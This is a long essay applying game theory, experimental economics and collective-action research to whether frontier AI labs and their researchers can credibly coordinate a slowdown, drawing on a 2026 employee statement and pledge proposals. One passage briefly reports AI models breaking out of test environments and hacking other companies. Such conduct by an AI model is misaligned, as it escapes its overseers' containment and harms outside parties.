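Aumann's reasoning starts with a lab that has already decided to race. Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that a speaker might choose its words first and its action afterwards. A cautious lab races only because it expects its rival to race. If it thinks its promise has persuaded the rival to pace, it does better by pacing too, so it keeps even a promise it had meant to break. Farrell granted that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses its action before it speaks. Labs are often in that position, or close to it, since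 they book computers and schedule training runs months ahead.

In a later reply, *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling assume that people think only a few steps ahead about each other and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The simplest player acts at random and is honest about it. A player one step up thinks everyone else is like that, and so believes what others say and responds to it. Because hunting the stag is too risky with a partner who acts at random, this player announces rabbits and hunts them. A player two steps up expects to be believed, and so announces the stag and hunts it, since a partner who believes the announcement will come along. If both players think at least two steps ahead, they always get the stag. This result requires only a slight preference for honesty, much weaker than the one needed to resist a real temptation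 to lie.

Both replies are about a speaker who would want to cooperate if believed. The bold lab would race even if its rival believed it, and the rival usually can't tell a bold lab from a cautious one. So the listener also has to judge how likely the speaker is to be willing to pace at all.

### How much a listener should update

Suppose a cautious lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is willing to slow down. The lab will slow down only if that chance is at least about 39%, so it races. Then the rival announces that it will slow down if others do. A willing rival would certainly say this, and an unwilling one would say it 60% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, all 30 willing ones would make the announcement, and so would 42 of the 70 unwilling ones. After hearing it, the lab should therefore put the chance that its rival is willing at 30 out of 72, or about 42%, which is just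 enough for the lab to slow down.

If unwilling rivals always made the statement, all 100 would speak and the chance that a speaker is willing would stay at 30%. This is Aumann's objection in terms of probability. But even a statement that can be faked would, with these numbers, change the listener's decision as long as unwilling rivals would make it less than 67% of the time.

A listener that is more suspicious of its rival needs better evidence. If it initially thought the rival was 10% likely to be willing to pace, it would pace only if unwilling rivals made the statement less than 17% of the time. A listener that fears catastrophe less, putting the loss at 300, must be 69% confident that its rival is willing. If it started at 30%, it would pace only if unwilling rivals made the statement less than 19% of the time.

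Even when the statement works, the margin is narrow. At 42%, the listener's expected payoff is about −36 if it paces and −38 if it races, because a listener that paces still has a 58% chance of doing so alone. A willing rival also has doubts, and will race if it expects the listener to. The listener therefore has to make a statement in return, and each lab has to know that the other has heard and believed its statement. If both start at 30% and both speak, each can reasonably put the chance that the other will pace at 42%, and two willing labs will both slow down.

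### Why an unwilling lab might keep quiet

All of this depends on some labs that are unwilling to follow through also declining to make the statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines speakers who find lying unpleasant or expensive in itself. They exaggerate, but their statements are still partly informative.

A lab's own staff are probably the most likely to penalise it for an empty promise. They can see whether anyone has prepared for a slowdown, and some of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who finds out that the promise is empty can resign, move to a competitor or talk to a reporter. A lab that means its promise has much less to fear from this, so the risk makes the statement more informative.

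Journalists can also quote a promise back at the company that broke it. But a promise to slow down if others do is tested only if others slow down. If every lab makes this promise and none slows down first, an insincere lab can repeat it for years without being caught.

Investors could discourage honest and dishonest statements alike. A company that told the public it would slow down while privately assuring shareholders that it wouldn't could face lawsuits. But a company that sincerely intended to slow down might say nothing for fear that its share price would fall, and this silence would make such statements less useful as evidence. Suppose willing labs made the statement only 80% of the time, and unwilling ones still made it 60% of the time. Hearing it would raise the listener's estimate that a lab was willing from 30% to only 36%, and the listener would go on racing.

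The temptation to lie depends on how seriously others take the statement. The bold lab gains 44, nearly half the value of the prize, if its rival switches to pacing. If its statement has a one-in-ten chance of causing that switch, lying is worth 4.4 on average, and a lab might not risk trouble with its staff for so little. If labs regularly acted on each other's statements, a lie would be worth several times as much, and unwilling labs would have more reason to tell one.

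### What happened when students could send messages

Economists have tested these arguments in the laboratory, mostly with students playing for small sums. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used a game in which a safe choice always earned 800 points. A risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and 0 if only one did. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, players who could not communicate never both took the risk. When one of them could announce a choice beforehand, both took the risk 53% of the time, and when both could, 90% of the time. Crawford thinks the messages reassured players, and did so more effectively when both could send them.

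A player who makes the safe choice in this game gets 800 whatever the other player does and gains nothing by misleading them, so Aumann's objection has little force here. Clark and colleagues removed this feature by changing a few payoffs. The safe choice now gave 900 if the other player took the risk and 700 otherwise, so even a player who meant to play safe wanted the other to take the risk. They ran both versions at the University of Manchester with 160 subjects, who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. Before each round, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ...".

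The players announced the risky choice about equally often in both versions. Pairs who had both announced it went through with it 93% of the time in the version with no reason to mislead, but 25% of the time in the version with Aumann's problem.

That result seems to strongly support Aumann, but *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports nearly the opposite from Barcelona. The 252 participants earned about $10 each and changed partners at random over ten rounds. In the main test, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. All the payoffs gave the writer a reason to mislead, yet the pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs who reached that outcome in each experiment.

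| Experiment | Reason to mislead? | No messages | One player writes | Both write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | 16% | 86% | – |

Charness repeated the test with Clark and colleagues' payoffs and still got 84%, so the payoffs do not explain the difference. It might come from having one writer instead of two, from using paper instead of a computer, or from what the students in each city expected of each other. Expectations seem to me the most interesting of these, because both groups were behaving sensibly. With the Manchester payoffs, a player should take the risk only if the other is at least 87.5% likely to do so. In Manchester, players who had both announced the risky choice made it only about half the time, too rarely to justify trusting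 them. In Barcelona, players who announced it followed through about 94% of the time, which was often enough.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When writers had to commit to a choice before writing the message, and readers knew this, pairs reached the better outcome only 38% of the time. Some groups still cooperated in nearly every round, while others almost entirely stopped cooperating. If a lab's rivals believe it has already made its plans, its statement is probably closer to this version of the experiment than to the one with the 86% rate.

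In another game in Crawford's survey, both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it. They coordinated 41% of the time without messages, 55% when both players could send a message, and 95% when only one player could. If labs are playing chicken, exchanging announcements may therefore do little to settle who gives way.

### Why talk helps even in a prisoner's dilemma

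In theory, a promise to cooperate should have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, and Charness found almost none. In 90 pairings, 79% of the players who wrote messages said they would cooperate, but only about one choice in ten was cooperative, and both players cooperated in only two of the pairings. Keeping a promise to a partner who also cooperated would have cost 30 pesetas, or about 20 American cents.

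Most other experiments give a more hopeful picture. David Sally reviewed 35 years of them in 1995 and found that letting people communicate made them considerably more cooperative. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, which is large by psychology's usual conventions. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Balliet also found that communication made more difference in larger groups, which is mildly encouraging for a race with more than two labs.

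The most likely explanation is that the players care about more than the money. Farrell and Rabin suggest that, for moderate stakes, people treat a prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, because they would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates than take advantage of them. Talk then reassures them as it would in any other assurance game. Some people also dislike lying even when it would pay. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let players write to a partner in their own words before the partner decided whether to trust them. Players who promised to cooperate usually did, even though breaking the promise paid more and the partner could not be sure who was to blame for a bad result. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt about letting down someone who is counting on you. A conversation or a personal letter probably creates more of this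 guilt than a mark on a printed slip, which may be why the promises in Barcelona were worth so little.

### From students to companies

Of this evidence, the findings about guilt apply least well to AI labs. A chief executive can feel bound by a promise, but the board can replace the chief executive, and the shareholders never made the promise. The stakes are also much larger. The bold lab gains 17, a sixth of the value of the prize, by breaking its word to a rival that paces. People who would not cheat a stranger out of a few dollars might still cheat a rival for hundreds of billions, especially if they could tell themselves that they owed it to their investors.

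The students also knew each other's payoffs. They might wonder whether a partner would trust them, but not whether the partner preferred to race alone, which is the main doubt in the updating example. These coordination experiments therefore show that talk can help two players who would both like to cooperate and know this about each other, but the labs don't yet know whether their rivals would like to cooperate.

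In other ways the students' task was harder than the labs'. Experimenters keep students anonymous and change their partners so that nobody can build a reputation, while the labs deal with the same few competitors for years. The students in Barcelona also had to be between 67% and 87.5% confident that their partners would cooperate before cooperating was worth the risk. Two labs that put the loss from catastrophe at 500 need to be only 39% confident, so a much weaker reassurance could be enough for them.

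Competition law offers some evidence about companies themselves. Farrell and Rabin describe two firms that dominate a market, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Aumann's objection applies to this offer, because each firm wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. Antitrust authorities nevertheless object when competitors talk about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense support the authorities. They add that such an offer is easier to believe if breaking the deal would leave the firms worse off than never making it, since a firm that planned to cheat would then have no reason to propose it.

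## Why would it matter that safety researchers speak in public?

A chief executive could honestly reassure a rival by telephone, and a worried researcher could honestly take the matter to a manager. A public statement also lets people know what others know, because everyone who hears it can see that others have heard it too. Game theorists call something common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

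In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) illustrates the difference with office email. If someone writes to fifty people by blind copy, each learns what the message says. If the sender copies them openly, each also learns that the other forty-nine have it. This hardly matters for a change of address, but it matters for a party invitation, because people want to know who else is coming.

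Chwe's political example is the price of bread in Egypt. When President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, there were major riots. The government then made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed.

He also retells an episode from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy*. A white foreman tells Wright and another Black worker, Harrison, that each is planning to stab the other. Neither is angry, but Harrison carries an open knife in his pocket until the two meet in a basement and talk. They are in an assurance game, since each wants peace if the other does. Harrison might have kept the knife even after learning that Wright wasn't angry, if he doubted that Wright knew the same about him.

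### Two labs and an unreliable email system

Nobody thinks through endless layers of "I know that you know", but in 1989 the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein constructed a case, the electronic mail game, in which no finite number of layers is enough for two players to coordinate. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, tell it as a story about two generals who must attack together, but it works equally well with two labs.

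Suppose Lab B puts the loss from catastrophe at 300, so it will pace only if it is at least 69% sure that Lab A will pace too. Lab A is either as cautious as B or bold, and B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is bold. If A is cautious, its computer automatically sends B an email confirming this. Each lab's computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, until a message is lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each lab sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

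If B receives nothing, either A is bold (a 30% chance) or A is cautious and its first email was lost (a 0.7% chance). B is therefore about 98% sure that A is bold, and it races.

Now suppose A is cautious and has sent its first email, but no confirmation arrives. Either the email never reached B, or it did and B's confirmation was lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because B can't send a confirmation unless the email arrives. If the email never reached B, B is racing. A can therefore be at most 49.75% sure that B will pace. That is well short of 69%, so A races too.

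B is in the same position if it has received one email, sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. There is a 50.25% chance that its confirmation was lost, in which case A is racing for the reason just given, so B races too. The same argument applies at every later step. Even if twenty emails got through, and each lab was certain that the other was cautious, certain that the other knew this, and so on for many more levels, both would still race.

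The trap depends on how much confidence the labs need. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, a player who acts alone loses 4 and two who act together gain 2 each, so a player has to be two-thirds sure that the other will act. But labs that put the loss at 500 need only 39% confidence, so 49.75% is enough. A cautious Lab A could then pace without waiting for confirmation, and Lab B could pace as soon as it received one email. Labs need less common knowledge if they think a catastrophe would be worse.

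### Why one announcement can do better than twenty emails

Morris and Shin show that the more demanding labs can also pace if they send fewer messages. Suppose A sends a single email and B's computer isn't set to reply. A is 99% sure that the email arrived, and once B reads it, B knows that A is cautious, so both can pace. The confirmations did harm because a lab that expects one and doesn't get it has a reason to worry.

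The solution relies on *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989), which replaces certainty with a probability, p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. If players would coordinate under common knowledge, and each would lose by departing from the plan alone, they can also coordinate under common p-belief for some p below one. For the two labs, p is 69% if the loss is 300 and 39% if it is 500. The chain of emails doesn't produce common 69% belief however long it runs, but one email without a reply produces common 99% belief.

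A well-reported public statement is closer to the single email. Rival labs can be nearly certain that everyone in the industry has seen it, and nobody waits for confirmation. Chwe adds that people recognise such occasions from experience, much as two people who make eye contact don't have to work out who knows what.

A public date also helps. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, messages always arrive, either instantly or a few seconds late, but the generals' clocks don't match. Each general waits until he is confident that the other has started, so neither ever starts. Two labs would avoid this problem if they publicly named the day they would begin to pace their development.

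Pacing is also a matter of degree, and near-common belief may not be enough to coordinate it. Morris and Shin imagine the generals, now retired, meeting every weekend somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and an indoor restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet, but they also want to be at the same spot. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong, say, 1% of the time. Each moves slightly towards where the other would go after a wrong forecast. Every round of this reasoning shrinks the distance between their dry-weather and wet-weather spots by 2%, until the only stable arrangement is to meet at one place whatever the weather. Labs don't have to match each other's speed so exactly, but the example suggests that a simple public trigger would be easier for them to follow than a promise to slow down in proportion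 to dangers that each measures privately.

Unlike the computer that sends the email in all these examples, a chief executive can lie. Publicity makes it common knowledge that the executive made a statement, but not that the statement is true. Publicity also doesn't help labs that are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why silence misleads

A lab's intentions depend partly on what its staff want, and staff may not know what their colleagues want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions surprise everybody. A government may look secure until a minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger. That encourages more people to join the opposition, and support for the government suddenly collapses.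 His *Now out of Never* applies the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their hostility to their governments misled both others and themselves about the chances of an uprising.

People can badly misjudge each other in this way even outside dictatorships. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% thought that most white people in their area did.

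The same thing could happen in an AI lab. A researcher who thinks the race is reckless sees colleagues working late on the next model and concludes that they are comfortable with the race. They see her working late too and draw the same conclusion about her. If she tells one friend in confidence, that friend learns her view, but nobody else's impression of her changes.

### Ten researchers

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on one person in such a group. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of 100, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person riots. Granovetter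 remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The table applies this to ten researchers who would like to say publicly that AI development is going too fast.

| How many others must speak before each researcher will | How many speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
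| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

In the top row, everyone speaks in turn. In the next, one researcher is slightly more nervous and wants two others to go first, so the cascade stops after one person. If the researcher with threshold 5 becomes more nervous instead, five people speak. If all ten researchers are eager but each needs one other person to start, nobody speaks.

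The bottom row starts from the group in which only one person spoke, but its most reluctant member, who had been waiting for all nine others, now speaks regardless. With two people speaking, two more join in, and soon everyone has spoken. Persuading that researcher to wait for only five others would have changed nothing. Somebody trying to start a cascade therefore has to find the point where too few people have spoken to prompt the next, which is hard when people hide their thresholds.

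People's thresholds depend on what they risk by speaking. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be more reluctant to strike than teachers who had it. At an AI lab, a wealthy co-founder may have a lower threshold than a new employee whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, because the co-founder has less to lose. Researchers presumably also care who has spoken, and one chief scientist may reassure them more than ten junior colleagues.

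A joint letter can get researchers to speak publicly even when the chain is broken. If organisers collect names privately and publish them only when all ten researchers have signed, each can count on nine others, so even the most reluctant will sign. This would work in every row of the table, including the one in which nobody would speak first.

### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatories soon after its release in late July 2026, and 1,224 by the following day. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask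 anyone to slow down yet.

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reprinted.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

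These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the staff counts include salespeople, lawyers and others who may not have been asked to sign. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

The signatures don't necessarily mean that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google DeepMind's, because people may wait for others to act first, as in Granovetter's crowds. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so an employee there had little to fear, while a researcher with the same opinions elsewhere might have waited for more senior names.

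John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing those mechanisms before the government became involved. "Common knowledge" is the precise term, because after July every frontier lab knew that senior people at its competitors wanted a way to slow down, and knew that its competitors knew the same about its own people.

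Some evidence suggests that the support had been hidden. Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely, wrote that the letter made him more hopeful, partly because he had not known that one could attract so many signatures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written detailed scenarios of an AI takeover, also raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose wisely, largely because of the letter. If two close observers had underestimated the support, many employees probably had too.

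But the signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. A rival lab that reads these comments learns that many insiders want the option to slow down, but learns much less about whether they would use it.

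The wording added to the uncertainty. Nate Soares thought that readers would take the statement's phrase "emerging risks" to mean current problems, such as models breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies, but that many signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous. Chwe argues that a message becomes common knowledge only to the extent that people know how others understand it. The statement made it common knowledge that more than a thousand insiders were concerned, but not how concerned they were.

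### A resignation and a number

Two Anthropic researchers were soon much more explicit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon said he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

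Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar admission two days before Coxon's post, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Each lab's leaders could now read that a senior researcher at their main competitor thought the competitor wasn't ready.

The July letter may have set off a cascade of these statements. Researchers who saw more than a thousand colleagues sign it had less reason to fear being alone. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had built an automated research intern, and the Hugging Face attack was still recent. Any of these could have prompted the same people to speak, and the order of events isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

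They also met with disbelief. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits. His complaint was about companies, but outsiders will also wonder why an employee who sees a 10% chance of extinction keeps working for a company in the race. That question still applies to Hubinger, though no longer to Coxon.

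### Whether to say all of it

Safety researchers had been arguing about this for years. In a 2023 forum essay, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour wrote that they kept hearing the same argument from people worried about AI. These people said that stopping AI progress would be best but was infeasible. They thought asking for it would make them look extreme, so it was better to advocate something modest and keep quiet about the rest.

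Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably gives people false beliefs. They also thought it was a terrible strategy. Politicians and others told them that they were in a minority among safety experts. Leahy and Alfour blamed experts who agreed with them privately but publicly endorsed responsible scaling policies, which let a company keep building stronger models as long as it adds safeguards. They told people who felt confined by the Overton window, the range of opinions that respectable people can express, "YOU ARE the Overton window". They were making Kuran's argument as a reproach, since anyone who stays quiet to look reasonable makes the next person who speaks look less reasonable.

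Soares took the same side in his 2025 essay *A case for courage*. He urged people in the field to say what they actually believe about the danger, and argued that listeners react badly to speakers who seem ashamed of their beliefs.

One reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay cited Sam Altman's US Senate testimony in May 2023. A senator asked Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to jobs. Altman talked about jobs too. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". The reader, who did not fully share the essay's position, thought that someone with such fears should describe them fully to an elected legislature.

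Other readers objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and this is honest as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another reader asked whether most of the people the essay accused held the beliefs it attributed to them. If they didn't, a rule that everyone must declare those beliefs would lead to people being accused of cowardice when they honestly disagree. This objection is serious because a colleague who stays silent may be frightened or may think the danger is small.

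### What discretion can buy

A researcher who stays on good terms with a lab or a ministry hears about decisions before they are made, and can sometimes change them. A researcher who denounces an employer may lose that access within a day. One reader who worked in animal advocacy told Leahy and Alfour that social movements rarely succeed without people who will compromise and start from what others already believe. Officials also remember who was right, so if a researcher predicts disaster too early or too often, a later and better-founded warning may get less attention.

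Some researchers who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause now think it was premature, much as Amodei does. An early demand can use up political support that would be more useful later, when there is clearer evidence of danger and AI models can do more of the safety research during a pause.

But this is an argument about when to ask for a pause, and a researcher can describe the danger without asking for one. The Center for AI Safety's short 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It made no specific demand, and a legislator can still cite it. A researcher could add that a coordinated slowdown would be far better than the race, without saying that it should start this month. A politician considering an international agreement could then see that experts would support it. *Pacing the Frontier* took nearly the opposite approach,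 making a fairly specific request but giving guarded reasons for it.

Access to a chief executive also helps only if researchers use it to influence decisions. Someone who holds back public criticism for years to keep that access may find that the chief executive listens and carries on as before. Outsiders can't tell whether a quiet adviser has prevented something terrible or accomplished nothing, and the adviser may not know either. Hubinger's example suggests that the choice between access and candour is sometimes less stark, since he publicly criticised his employer's readiness while leading one of its safety teams. But his chief executive was about to call for a slower pace himself, and a junior researcher at a less sympathetic lab would be taking a bigger risk.

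### Leaving and staying

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to quit.

A researcher's resignation over safety is stronger evidence of concern than a warning from someone who stays, because the researcher gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. The lab may also lose skills that are hard to replace. If several well-known people leave together, others in the field will notice, and colleagues who have been waiting for someone else to go first may follow.

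The main reply is that the cautious researchers will be the ones who leave. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of whom would object to a reckless decision, and management gives way when at least 20 object. If 15 of the 30 resign, the remaining 15 are too few to stop such a decision, and the share of cautious researchers has fallen from 30% to about 18%. The lab may then hire replacements who are happy to race. Its promises to slow down would also become less believable, because the staff most likely to expose an empty promise would have left.

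With different numbers, the argument favours leaving. If only 10 of the 100 would object, they have no power to lose by leaving, and their departure might alarm the public. If the 30 have never used their power, they too would lose little by leaving. The strength of the reply to Bengio therefore depends on what cautious staff have prevented from the inside, and labs rarely publish that. Safety research is a separate reason to stay, since much of it needs access to the newest models, but a lab can also use the results to build stronger models sooner.

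Researchers who leave a lab can speak freely but soon know less about what it is doing. Coxon's account of Anthropic was current when he resigned, but it will be out of date a year after that. Researchers who stay can keep correcting the public's understanding of the lab, if their employer allows it.

### Pledges to stop work together

Researchers face a smaller version of the labs' problem. One who stops work alone loses a job and barely slows anything, but several hundred stopping together might slow the whole industry. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a 2026 forum proposal, would have each researcher promise to stop advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic,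 Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A website would verify each pledger's employer and keep the names secret until every lab reached N pledges. Meanwhile, it would publish the number of pledges from each lab, labelling the labs only as A, B, C and so on, so pledgers could see how close the condition was to being met and prepare for it. As with the letter that appears only when all ten researchers have signed, nobody would have to go first. The author hopes that the numbers would make an impression even if the condition were never met, since promising to give up work shows more conviction than agreeing that work should slow down.

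N is difficult to choose. The labs could reach 20 fairly easily, but 20 absences would hardly slow OpenAI, and it could dismiss all 20. A walkout of 500 would hurt a lab, and management would find it hard to sack everyone, but few labs would reach that number. Only Anthropic had more than 500 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* in Trask's count, and signing that letter was a far smaller sacrifice than walking out would be.

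Requiring every lab to reach N makes the pledge much safer for each researcher, because no lab's staff will stop work while a rival's staff continue. But it also means that one reluctant lab can keep the pledge from taking effect. If each of the seven labs had an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would is about 21%. In practice, the chances differ between labs. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signatories in July had nobody from xAI, and according to the proposal, researchers in China would face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. Dropping the Chinese labs would make the condition easier to meet, but American researchers would then stop while their Chinese counterparts continued.

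Keeping pledges secret also causes problems. The website has to confirm that a pledger works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Many researchers at American firms are not citizens, and those on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, so even a small risk of exposure could deter them from pledging. The public also has to trust the website's totals. Someone who wanted to embarrass the campaign could try to add false pledges, and pledgers would find out how many of the others were real only when the names appeared.

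A subtler problem is that signing becomes riskier as the running total nears its target. When a lab has 40 of the 100 pledges it needs, signing carries almost no risk because nobody expects to have to stop work, but the hundredth signature could end careers. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and some would surely use that clause to back out. Those who remained would have to ask whether the others would really walk out, which puts them back in an assurance game, although publishing the names would at least shame anyone who kept working.

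A low number of pledges might mislead people as badly as silence does. The author suggests that if researchers refused to pledge, governments would have evidence that the industry can't regulate itself. But a politician could equally conclude that the researchers aren't very worried, when they had actually refused because of visas, mortgages and doubts about the website.

A walkout also works only while labs need the people who walk out. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The reader also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, and that a year-long stoppage would therefore need people at xAI to join. The proposal's author thought that labs still needed their researchers but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect.

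## When is a promise to slow down believable?

A rival can learn something from a promise to slow down if a lab that didn't mean it would lose too much by making it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the principle using job applicants. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to anyone without it. Earning the diploma takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in pay for a less able worker, but only 0.75 for an able one. Since the diploma raises pay by 1, only the able workers get it. Employers can then rely on it to identify them, even though the education makes nobody more productive. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that someone with different abilities or intentions would lose too much by imitating.

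### What a signal would have to cost

In the example with two labs, the bold lab gets 20 if both race. If it can convince its rival that it is cautious, the rival paces and the bold lab gets 64 by racing alone, so it would give up as much as 44 to look cautious. A cautious lab gets −60 if both race and 39 if both pace, so it would give up as much as 99 to convince its rival. A sacrifice of more than 44 and less than 99 therefore shows that a lab is cautious, because a bold lab would not make it.

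The whole prize is worth 100 on this scale. If that meant $1 trillion, a lab would have to give up more than $440 billion to prove its good intentions. A cautious lab that gave up 45 would end with −6 even if the sacrifice convinced its rival. That is better than −60, but much worse than the 39 it would get if its rival trusted it without the sacrifice.

Signals that require a smaller sacrifice can still be useful. A listener that thinks its rival is 30% likely to be willing to pace needs to be only 39% sure to be persuaded, so a signal that deters one bold lab in three from sending it would just be enough. The sacrifice needed to distinguish bold labs from cautious ones is also smaller if the signal is unlikely to work. Suppose a sacrifice has a one-in-ten chance of persuading a rival to pace, and the lab sees how the rival reacts before making its own choice. Before subtracting the sacrifice,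 the bold lab gains 4.4 on average and the cautious lab 9.9, so only the cautious lab would be willing to sacrifice 8. But if rivals came to trust sacrifices of that size, a bold lab would gain more by making one, and the sacrifice would stop being good evidence.

The two labs can also lose different amounts from the same act, as Spence's workers did from education. A lab that wants to slow down loses little by moving engineers from training new models to safety, while a lab that secretly plans to race needs those engineers for training. If the cautious lab would lose 10 from the move and the bold lab 50, the move would distinguish the labs and leave the cautious one with most of what it gained.

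### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compared two ways for a national leader to show that a threat is serious. A leader can sink costs by spending money now that is gone whatever happens next, for example on moving troops to a border. Or a leader can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

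A lab sinks costs when it delays a training run, and ties its hands when it makes a promise that carries a penalty if broken. Sinking 44 can only show whether the lab is bold or cautious, but a large enough penalty can change what it does. The bold lab gains only 17 by racing when its rival paces (64 instead of 47), so it would keep its promise if the penalty were more than 17. It would then never incur the penalty, and its rival would no longer need to know which type of lab it was.

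Somebody has to impose the penalty, though. Voters can remove a president who backs down, but a lab answers mainly to investors, who might be pleased if it broke a promise to slow down. A lab could place shares with an independent trustee and forfeit them if it raced, but on the same scale the shares would have to be worth more than $170 billion. A binding promise can also hurt the lab that makes it. If a cautious lab had promised to pace whatever happened and its rival raced, it would get −90 unless it broke the promise and took the penalty.

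### Anthropic's six-week delay

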